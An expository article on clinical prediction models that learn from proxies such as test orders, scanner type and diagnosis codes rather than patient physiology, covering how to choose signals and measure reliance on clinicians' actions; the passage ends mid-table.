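# Correcting clinical prediction models that rely on proxies instead of the patient's physiological state

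## Physiological state, proxies and how a model comes to use them

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses data about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease, or will have some outcome, such as death or kidney failure, within a stated time. Its developers fit the rule for calculating that probability to the records of past patients rather than writing it themselves, and the fitting can pick up anything in those records that tends to go with the outcome. This includes information about the patient's body, but also about the doctor who ordered a test, the clerk who coded a diagnosis or the machine that took an image. A model that relies on information about doctors, clerks and machines can predict very well where it was developed and then do worse on a ward where they work differently.

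### Two models and their parts

In 2019 Tomašev and colleagues published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function common in hospital patients. The data are the electronic records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, divided into six-hour blocks of drugs, laboratory results, vital signs and diagnosis codes. Every six hours the model estimates the patient's risk of developing acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. It detected 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that required dialysis. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues later trained fifteen new copies of the model for *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

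The input can also be an image. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model to estimate the probability that a frontal chest X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, shows pneumonia. Their 158,323 images came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

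Both models are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for one patient is called its activation. In the kidney model, the first layers turn codes into numbers, three recurrent layers carry information forward from one six-hour block to the next, and the last layer produces the risk. The X-ray network has 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, so nobody can work out its rule by reading them. Researchers therefore compute attributions, which are scores for how much each pixel, laboratory value or internal feature contributed to a prediction.

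Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the recorded outcomes. Retraining repeats this process, usually on altered data or with an altered loss. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a finished model and adjusts them further, often on a smaller dataset. Zech and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a network already trained to classify everyday photographs.

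Two measures of model quality recur in this field, AUROC and calibration. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Ranking at random gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends on which patients are compared. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), the AUROC for fluid in the lung tissue was 0.900 among the quarter of patients in whom the finding was least likely before the image, and 0.812 among the quarter in whom it was most likely. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients who receive a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about a fifth should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, because doubling every predicted risk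 changes the calibration but not the ranking.

### State and proxy

The physiological state is the condition of the patient's body at the time of prediction. Clinicians observe it only indirectly, through measurements such as blood pressure, laboratory values and images. A proxy is a signal that predicts the outcome through care, paperwork, equipment or social circumstance rather than through that state.

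A single laboratory test can carry both physiological and operational information. D'Amour and colleagues treat the value of a test as physiological and its timing as operational, since night staffing and the hour of the ward round affect when a nurse draws blood. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) make the same division in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*. They call a record clinician-initiated if it exists because of a clinician's decision, such as a non-routine test order, a prescription or a referral, but they count the result of even a specially ordered test as a measurement of the patient. The division is useful but rough. D'Amour and colleagues concede that kidney function varies over the day, so the timing of a blood sample also carries a little physiological information.

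Many proxies begin with a care decision. A doctor who suspects sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection, orders a lactate test or calls a specialist, and the order predicts sepsis before any result arrives. Treatment can also leave proxies in images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes this problem for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Popular X-ray collections contain many images taken after treatment, with a drain already in the chest, so a network can learn to detect the drain and then do worse on untreated patients. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a lactate order may reflect a doctor's suspicion or just a screening protocol, and constructs a case in which the two produce identical data,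 so that telling them apart requires knowing how the ward works.

Proxies can also come from documentation. Routine records reflect coding conventions and patterns of missing data, as the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes, and both vary between institutions. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* describes COVID-19 models that relied on the fonts of hospitals' annotations printed on images. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, reports that even curated clinical variables can act as shortcuts when they stand in for the label.

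Acquisition proxies come from the equipment and its settings. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. The metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers later found that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of the machine predicted pneumonia even within one hospital.

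The remaining proxies are social and demographic: sex, age, race and type of insurance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and brain scans among the images in which such attributes can act as unintended predictors. The label "proxy" needs the most care here, because age can also be a cause of the disease. A network may also encode age without using it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* found that how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor measure of how much its predictions depend on that attribute.

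Using these proxies differs from data leakage, in which a model learns from information that did not yet exist at the time of prediction. A lactate order that a doctor placed at two o'clock is legitimately available to a model making a prediction at three. As Yang and colleagues stress, leakage checks will not flag the order, even though it reflects the doctor's suspicion.

### Why ordinary training favours the proxy

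Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over past patients. The average contains no term for the reason behind a correlation. Yang and colleagues put this exactly. Let W be the outcome, A the entries that record care actions and V all the other inputs, and let L* be the lowest average logarithmic loss that any model could reach with the inputs in brackets. Then

L*(V) − L*(V, A) = I(W; A | V)

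where the right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which A reduces the uncertainty about W for someone who already has V. If the orders hold any information about the outcome that the vital signs and results lack, the best model that uses them has a lower loss than the best model that does not. It makes no difference that the information was in a doctor's head first. The equation concerns ideal models and does not guarantee that a particular training run will find the gain, but a further tendency pushes real networks the same way. They prefer simple features to complex ones, which Boland and colleagues describe under the name of simplicity bias, and a chest drain is a good deal easier to find than the faint edge of a collapsed lung.

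An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp against a reference, and the same recording can exist in several versions with different references. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) trained classifiers on EEGs in which one reference was associated with an abnormal diagnosis. Changing only the reference of a recording then flipped the prediction, although the patient's brain and diagnosis had not changed. The classifiers had learned to rely on the reference because of its association with the diagnosis in the training data.

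Whether a model must use a proxy to score well depends on its other inputs. Dermatologists sometimes draw in ink around a suspicious mole, and D'Amour and colleagues point out that if the ink reflects findings the photograph does not show, the best-scoring model has to use it. In many other problems, the physiological inputs would be enough. Many rules then score about equally well, and training produces one of them more or less by chance. Removing the ink lowers accuracy on familiar data, but removing a proxy the model never needed may not. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the timestamps from the kidney model, its test score stayed the same, a result they call preliminary.

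Reliance on a proxy becomes a shortcut when the proxy's link to the outcome breaks as circumstances change. The link may weaken, vanish or reverse. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) illustrates the problem with a case in which the link reverses.

### Lactate at two hospitals

Suppose that 10% of patients at each of two hospitals have sepsis. Doctors at hospital A order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient, which happens with 80% of septic patients and 10% of the others. Hospital B tests by protocol, and 95% of septic patients and 90% of the others get the test.

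| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Septic, lactate ordered | 80 | 95 |
| Not septic, lactate ordered | 90 | 810 |
| Share septic among those with an order | 47% | 10.5% |
| Share septic among those without an order | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| AUROC of "lactate ordered" | 0.85 | 0.525 |

A model that learned at hospital A to predict sepsis only from whether lactate was ordered gives every patient with an order a risk of 47%. At hospital B, the true risk for patients with an order is 10.5%. The model therefore predicts about 4.5 times the true risk for the nine in ten patients who have an order, and half the true risk for the rest. Its average prediction at hospital B is 43%, while 10% of patients there are septic, although no patient's physiology has changed.

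Training would still produce this rule because it lowers the loss at hospital A. The logarithmic loss for a patient is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. At hospital A, a model that predicts 10% for every patient has an average loss of 0.325, and the lactate rule reduces it to 0.212. The difference, 0.113, is the mutual information in the equation above when the model has no other inputs. At hospital B, the same rule has an average loss of 0.608, far worse than predicting 10% for every patient.

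A hospital could notice this failure by counting orders, since the share of patients with a test jumps from 17% to 90.5%. Yang and colleagues give an example in which counting would not help. Two groups of clinicians each see patients of whom half have the condition, and each group takes some action for half of its patients, so the action is equally common in both. The first group's judgement is right 90% of the time and the second's 60%. A model trained on an equal mix of both groups predicts a 75% risk whenever the action was taken. Among the patients for whom it was taken, 90% in the first group and 60% in the second have the condition, so the prediction is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

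### Why the test score does not expose it

Developers normally hold back some patients from training and report the model's score on those. Zech and colleagues held back 20% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients. This can reveal that a model has memorised its training cases, but it can't detect a shortcut, because the test patients passed through the same wards and machines as the training patients. The lactate rule, for example, really would score an AUROC of 0.85 on held-back patients from hospital A.

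The X-ray model shows how large the effect can be. After training on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, it reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-back images from both. A rule that used only the hospital reached 0.861, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. AUROC measures how often a patient with pneumonia is ranked above one without it. In this mixture the first usually came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so knowing the hospital was usually enough to rank them correctly. The model's AUROC was lower within each hospital system (0.805 and 0.733) and on images from Indiana, which were not used in training (0.815).

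Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the proxy while keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the two hospital systems had equal rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on held-out images from those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on held-out images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The fall is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise in the internal score is clear. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers often test only on the population that supplied the training data, so the internal score is the one many report.

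Test scores also fail to distinguish between models that differ in their reliance on proxies. The fifteen copies of the kidney model scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the standard test set (normalised area under the precision-recall curve). When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the time of day in the test records and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the kidneys, the scores fell and spread further apart. Two copies that differed only in their random starting weights responded very differently to these changes, and a buyer could not have told from their standard test scores which one to prefer.

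Testing a model at a second hospital is a better way to find shortcuts, but it can still miss them. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that external data may contain the same shortcut, in which case the model's score stays high. For example, hospitals nearly everywhere use chest drains to treat pneumothorax, so a model that detects drains may score well at other hospitals and still miss pneumothorax in an untreated patient in an emergency department.

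Post-hoc correction is any change to a model after its first training that makes it rely less on a proxy, whether by retraining, editing or intervening at the moment of prediction. Three steps come before it. The first is to decide which signals are acceptable for the intended use, since a clinical order that misleads an early-warning tool may be a proper input to one that plans staffing. The second is to measure how much of the model's performance depends on the unwanted signals, which also gives a baseline for judging any correction. The third is to find where these signals enter, whether in the labels, the inputs or the layers of the network. After correction, the model has to be tested, above all on patients in whom the proxy does not match the disease.

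## Deciding which signals a model should use

Whether a model should use a signal depends on the decision that the prediction will inform. A rule that keeps physiological signals and removes proxies is too simple. A fact about the patient's body can mislead a model because it changes the care the patient receives, and a measurement of the body can be wrong. Some proxies contain information about the patient that no instrument has recorded.

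### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large research project, Cost-Effective HealthCare, tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets, which holds 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. In the original project, neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, including the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

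The researchers asked the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, about the pattern. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought it was probably real. They reasoned that asthmatic patients pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals then admit most of them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, and treat them aggressively. This could bring their mortality below that of other patients. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on the doctors' judgement rather than an experiment.

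The rule was therefore true of the records. But the records show who died after receiving care, and the care differed between patients. If x is what the hospital knows about a patient on arrival and t is the care that follows, then

P(death | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(death | x, t)

A model fitted to past records estimates the left-hand side, which averages over the kinds of care such patients usually get. To decide whether to admit this patient, a clinician instead needs the risk of death if the patient goes home.

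Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% die, and 10% stay at home, where 25% die. Overall, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7% of them die, compared with 11% of all other patients. A model that predicts 7% for asthmatic patients is perfectly calibrated. But a hospital that takes 7% to mean "low risk" and sends them all home would raise their mortality to 25%, or higher still if doctors had previously kept only the mildest cases at home. Testing the model on held-back patients would not reveal the danger, because those patients received the old care. Unlike the model in the lactate example, which failed when it moved to another hospital, this one fails in its own hospital as soon as doctors act on it.

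The project team inferred that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, though nobody could read the networks to check. They knew how to repair that pattern, but they worried about similar ones they had not noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler model with one readable weight for each input. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model made up mostly of one readable curve per input to the same data. It had an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It gave lower risks to patients with asthma, and also to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early and aggressive care explains the latter two patterns as well.

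The original model would be good for an insurer because, as Caruana points out, an insurer setting money aside wants to know how many patients will survive under the care they actually get. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues make a related distinction between diagnosis and prognosis. Whether a patient has pneumonia does not generally depend on what the doctor does next, but a forecast of death assumes a certain standard of care. Treatment can therefore make a prognostic model's predictions wrong even if all its inputs describe the patient's body.

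### When the measurement is wrong

Pulse oximetry shows a different weakness of physiological signals, because skin pigment interferes with the measurement. A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen, by sending red and infrared light through a finger and comparing how much of each the tissue absorbs. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, found that pigment makes the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen.

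Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip devices on 903 patients in English intensive care units. The National Health Service had supplied these devices to people with COVID-19 at home. The researchers compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples and measured each patient's skin tone with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies had relied on recorded ethnicity. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin.

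An error of one point matters near a threshold. The NHS scheme advised patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the device, and in 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. These patients were on ventilators, and the study did not assess hospital bedside monitors, so the figures may not apply to other settings. But hospital readings have shown a similar problem. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case, cites an earlier study of patients whose oximeters showed 92% to 96%. The true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients.

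A correction that makes a model rely less on clinicians' actions and more on oximeter readings would carry this error into the model. The model might even need the patient's skin tone as an input to interpret the reading, in which case removing all information about skin tone could harm the patients it was meant to protect. Improving the oximeter would be a better solution. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) calculate in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* that single-wavelength light sources could reduce the number of patients whose low oxygen goes unnoticed. Outcome labels can be poor measurements too, as when the cost of a patient's care is used as a proxy for how much care the patient needs.

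### Using what clinicians already know

Model builders disagree about whether a model should use signals that come from clinicians. Some think a test order or an extra entry in the notes reflects real knowledge about the patient, and that a model may use it as long as it predicts the outcome. Nurses notice things that the record does not capture well, such as a change in pallor, or blood pressure that recovers slowly after they turn a patient in bed. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review by Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), reports that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* goes further and treats patterns in what clinicians record as signs of their expert concern.

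The best evidence for this view is a trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from how nurses document their observations. It shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or continue usual care. Over 60,893 hospital stays, the hazard of death, roughly the risk at any given moment in hospital, was 35.6% lower in the units with the icon (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, which is consistent with teams acting sooner.

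The trial compared the system with usual care, so it doesn't show whether a system built on vital signs would have done as well. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, compared the two kinds of signal using records from intensive care units in 208 American hospitals. A standard score that adds up points for vital signs and consciousness had an AUROC of 0.67 for predicting death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. A model that used only how often staff recorded observations also reached 0.67, and a model with both reached 0.71. Part of the gain over the standard score may come from fitting, because the researchers fitted the combined model to the data but left the standard score's points unchanged. They also fitted the recording-frequency model, so the combined model's gain over it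 is better evidence, and it suggests that physiology adds predictive information to the nurses' behaviour.

The opposing view is that a tool meant to advise clinicians must add to what they already suspect. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues hold that the developer must show that it does. *Behind the paper*, a summary of their work, gives the example of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. A model that uses the fact that the test was ordered can predict heart attacks accurately but be of no use to the doctor who ordered it, because that doctor already suspected a heart attack. One way to check for this is to compare the model with one that uses only clinicians' actions.

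Such a model can also do harm. Suppose a doctor suspects a serious condition and orders a test, and the result is normal. The doctor may rule the condition out, but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues expect that some doctors would then investigate further to find out why the risk is high. Their behaviour would no longer match the records used to train the model, and its predictions could become less accurate.

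Much of this dispute is about who receives the prediction. A doctor who orders a troponin test learns nothing new from a model that uses that order as a signal, but CONCERN passes a nurse's unspoken worry on to physicians who may not have known about it. The trial is good evidence that this can help patients, but weaker evidence for using any clinician's action that happens to be predictive, since the system depends on nurses continuing to watch and record as they did before. Columbia University Irving Medical Center quotes Rossetti as saying that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

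Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues accept clinicians' actions as inputs for planning staff and beds. They also propose running a model based on clinicians' actions alongside one based on the patient's physiology. If a doctor's actions after a lung scan suggest low risk but an image model predicts high risk, someone should look at the scan again. A single model that combined both kinds of signal would hide that disagreement.

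### Four questions for each signal

These cases lead to four questions, which a developer should put to each signal with a particular decision in mind.

1. Is the signal available when the model makes its prediction? *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that a model with an added input for treatment would probably learn that asthma raises the risk of death. At the moment of admission, however, the treatment has not yet happened. Coarse timestamps make availability hard to check. The hospital charges that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used gave no reliable order of events within a day.

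2. Is it stable across sites and years? Clinicians' habits differ between hospitals, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest this as a reason why models need retraining when they move. Measurements can be unstable too. A hospital that buys a different brand of oximeter may change the error in its readings.

3. Will the model's own output change it? If an alarm prompts doctors to order a test, the order no longer reflects only their own suspicion. The nurses in the CONCERN trial could see the icon, so it may have altered how often they recorded observations. Mortality was lower anyway, but each site ran the trial for only a year.

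4. Does it reflect treatment that the decision would withdraw? Asthma in the admission model is the standard example. The records alone rarely settle this question, because a developer has to know what care the signal brings about and what staff will do when the predicted risk is low.

Some answers matter more than others. A signal that arrives too late has to be excluded. One that varies between sites may still be usable if each hospital checks and recalibrates the model. If the model's output will change a signal, that signal needs monitoring once the model is in use. If a signal reflects treatment that the decision would withdraw, a high test score does not justify using it, because the score came from patients who received the treatment.

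### Five signals in an early-warning tool

The example in this section is a tool that estimates each ward patient's risk of dying within 24 hours. Doctors see the estimate and watch high-risk patients more closely and low-risk patients less closely. The answers below are judgements for this use, and another hospital might reasonably judge differently.

| Signal | Available in time? | Stable? | Changed by the output? | Reflects treatment that could stop? |
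|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate order | Yes, once a doctor places it | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Lactate value | Yes, once the result is back | Mostly | Only whether it exists | Yes, if treatment lowered it |
| Palliative care referral | Yes, once a doctor makes it | No | Yes | It often reflects limits on treatment |
| Portable-scanner label | Yes | No | Seldom | Unlikely |
| Patient's sex | Yes | Depends on the outcome | No | Possibly, if care differs by sex |

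The lactate order is a poor input here because its meaning depends on the hospital's testing protocol, as in the example of the two hospitals, and because an alarm about a patient is likely to trigger more orders. It also gives the ordering doctor no new information.

The model should use the lactate value because it measures the patient's physiological state, but the value is recorded only if a clinician orders the test, and a model can learn from its absence. In the pneumonia data, a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model of Caruana and colleagues predicted a lower risk for these patients, presumably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. Treatment also makes lactate harder to interpret, because a normal value after hours of intravenous fluids does not mean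 that the patient would be safe without them.

A palliative care referral may predict death better than any other signal, and it is probably the most dangerous to use without thought. It often follows a decision by the patient, family and doctors to limit treatment, so later deaths partly reflect that decision. A model could learn to assign high risks to similar patients who have made no such choice, and if those high risks prompt more referrals, its predictions will help bring about the pattern it learned. One solution is to exclude referred patients and build the tool for everyone else. Rossetti and colleagues excluded patients in palliative or hospice care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders, and Wan and colleagues excluded patients receiving comfort care.

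A model should not use the portable-scanner label. The label can indicate how ill a patient is, since staff often bring the scanner to people who are too ill to go to the radiology department. But doctors on the ward already know who is confined to bed, and the label's meaning varies with each hospital's equipment and routines. Removing the label may not be enough if the model also uses the X-ray image, because a neural network can identify the scanner from the image.

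Whether a model should use sex as an input depends on the disease. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* says that ignoring sex may make a model worse for conditions such as breast cancer and male-pattern hair loss, but warns that relying on it can increase errors for men with breast cancer. The paper calls the effect of such an attribute a shortcut when it makes the model's performance less equal between groups without considerably improving it, and leaves the user to decide what counts as considerable. In the early-warning tool, sex can help interpret other inputs, since the same creatinine level can mean different kidney function in a man and a woman. This is a reason to keep sex as an input, provided the developers report the tool's errors separately for men and women and ask whether the hospital treats them differently for the same illness.

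## Measuring how much a model depends on clinicians' actions

Once a developer has decided which signals a model should not use, the next step is to measure how much of its performance comes from them. In models built on hospital records, these signals are mostly clinicians' actions, such as ordering a test. Records usually store a test's order and its result separately, so a developer can train models with and without the actions and compare their performance. The procedure has five steps.

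1. Fix the moment of prediction, and remove every input that the record did not yet contain at that moment.
2. Train three models on the same patients with the same algorithm: one on measured values, one on clinicians' actions and one on both. A fourth model, trained only on age, sex and other facts known at admission, shows how much the others add.
3. Compare the models on held-back patients, with confidence intervals.
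4. Find the patients for whom values and actions disagree, and see which of the two the combined model follows.
5. Score the model again on predictions it made before clinicians acted.

The model trained on actions alone is the clinician-action baseline, which a tool meant to tell clinicians something new has to beat.

### Diagnosis codes from after the stay

American hospitals code each stay using the International Classification of Diseases, and they finalise these codes only after the patient has left or died. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions. Three kinds of model reached AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976.

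The codes that raised the odds of death most included cardiac arrest (odds ratio 220), brain death (113) and an encounter for palliative care (98). This is data leakage, which makes such a model useless at the bedside. One of the models also gave weight to a superficial injury of the cornea. The researchers suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code would reflect the doctor's priorities more than the condition of the eye.

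The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that same stay, although according to the databases' documentation these codes are assigned after discharge. The review didn't cover private hospital data, where the rate could be higher or lower.

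Keeping only the conditions flagged "present on admission" doesn't solve the problem, because coders assign that flag after they assign the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each item. Codes from earlier admissions can be safe if nobody has edited them since, and so can a dated problem list. This cleaning has to come before any comparison of models, because late codes left among the "values" would make physiology appear to predict death far better than it does.

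### Values against actions

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well laboratory results and clinicians' actions predict survival, using data from 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they picked one result per patient at random and used it to predict whether the patient was alive three years later. They then made the same prediction from the timing of the test, using the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last test of the same kind. All the models also included age, sex and race.

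For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on predictions of survival from age, sex and race. In 118 of these (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did. White blood cell counts illustrate why, since doctors rarely test a healthy person's blood at four in the morning. Of the patients with a normal count at that hour, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at four in the afternoon and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one.

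Part of this pattern comes from mixing hospital wards with outpatient clinics, since early-morning tests mostly come from inpatients. When Agniel and colleagues controlled for the setting, the association between hour and survival weakened but did not disappear. The hour of a test would probably improve predictions less in a tool used only on ward patients. A single result also gives little information about a patient, and a model with dozens of results might predict better than one based on timing.

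Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues built a baseline model from demographic and admission details and the itemised charges for the first calendar day in hospital. They used 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The charges record what staff did, such as running two troponin tests and giving aspirin, but include no test results, vital signs or notes. The model's AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. A published model that used full records had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

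The researchers describe the two sets of scores as close, but the gap for death is considerable: the charges model ranks 11% of patient pairs wrongly and the full-record model 5%. This gap does not measure how much physiological data improves prediction, because the two models saw different patients. The full-record model also had 24 hours of data and separate tuning for each of its two hospitals, whereas the charges model had half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. The study shows that actions and admission details are enough for an AUROC of 0.89, but it cannot show why the full-record model reached 0.95.

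In a further test, a model trained only on heart-attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the model trained on all patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that the same action means different things in different contexts, and that a model can use it better once a doctor has made the diagnosis. An AUROC across all patients therefore partly reflects diagnoses that doctors have already made. Developers of a tool for one disease should calculate the clinician-action baseline among patients with that disease.

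In a 2026 Research Square preprint, researchers trained all three models on the same patients, which allowed a comparison that was not possible in the charges study. They used 305,732 admissions from MIMIC-IV and held back 45,805 for testing. Their main models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Outcome | Values | Test ordering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
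| Death in hospital | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Sepsis | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.882 | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.705 | 0.702 | 0.705 |

Ordering alone predicts death and sepsis almost as well as values alone, and adding it to the values raises the AUROC by only 0.002. This gain is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals for death are 0.925 to 0.939 for values and 0.927 to 0.941 for both. The gap between values and ordering is wider for kidney injury. Logistic regression and random forests gave similar results, except that ordering slightly outperformed values for sepsis in logistic regression (0.902 against 0.897).

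Clinicians' orders could predict an outcome simply because the outcome's definition includes an order. Sepsis labels often require that a doctor has prescribed antibiotics, and diagnosing kidney injury from creatinine requires a creatinine test. Retraining the ordering model without these inputs lowered its AUROC from 0.913 to 0.897 for sepsis and from 0.835 to 0.833 for kidney injury, so the definitions explain only a little of its success.

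Night staffing does not seem to explain it either, as the ordering model predicted death about equally well for patients admitted at night (0.916) and by day (0.901). Chronic illness is harder to rule out. The ordering model did just as well among patients with no recorded chronic disease, but the records probably omit a good deal of chronic disease, since these patients made up 84% of the test set and the median age in the full cohort was 61.

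### What missing values reveal

The "values" model in such a comparison may still depend on clinicians' actions, even after the developer has deleted every order from the data, because blanks show which tests nobody ordered. Agniel and colleagues found that the presence of a test, whatever its result, predicted survival for 233 of their 272 tests. The odds of dying were 1.45 times as high for patients with a white cell count as for other patients of the same age, sex and race. The odds were lower for 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors at those hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

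Common ways of handling blanks do not remove this information. Many tree-based models can send blanks down a separate branch. If the developer fills each blank with the average, thousands of patients have exactly the same number, and a flexible model can learn to recognise it. The zeros for blood urea nitrogen in the pneumonia data had this effect. Carrying the last result forward creates exact repeats, which show that no new test took place. Summaries also contain information about testing. For example, the difference between a patient's highest and lowest potassium tends to grow with the number of tests.

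Two checks can measure the leak. The first replaces every result with a 1 and every blank with a 0, then trains a model on that table. If the model predicts well, the values table contains a strong record of which tests clinicians ordered. The second check shuffles each test's results among the patients who had that test, then retrains the values model. The blanks stay in place but the results belong to the wrong patients, so any advantage over the model with admission facts alone comes from the blanks. If the leak is large, the developer can limit the values model to measurements that nearly everyone receives on a schedule, such as routine vital signs. This gives a cleaner estimate of what physiology contributes but discards informative results.

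The preprint's values model appears to have had some actions among its inputs, because removing the antibiotic flags also lowered its AUROC for sepsis, from 0.923 to 0.915. A model trained only on laboratory results and vital signs would have had no such flags to remove. Removing the creatinine orders, by contrast, did not change the values model's result for kidney injury. None of the preprint's supplementary tables reports a model trained on blanks alone, so the values model's score of 0.932 for death is best read as reflecting both the values and whatever information the blanks carry. If the blanks carry much information, the gain of 0.002 from adding ordering understates what ordering would add to physiology alone.

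### Which signal the combined model follows

A gain of only 0.002 suggests that values and actions hold much the same information, as the equation from Yang and colleagues implies. The combined model can take that information from either, so the small gain does not show that it makes little use of test ordering.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order lactate for nearly everyone with abnormal vital signs. One model uses only the vital signs, and another uses only the lactate orders.

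| Vital signs and order | Septic | Not septic | Risk from vital signs | Risk from orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
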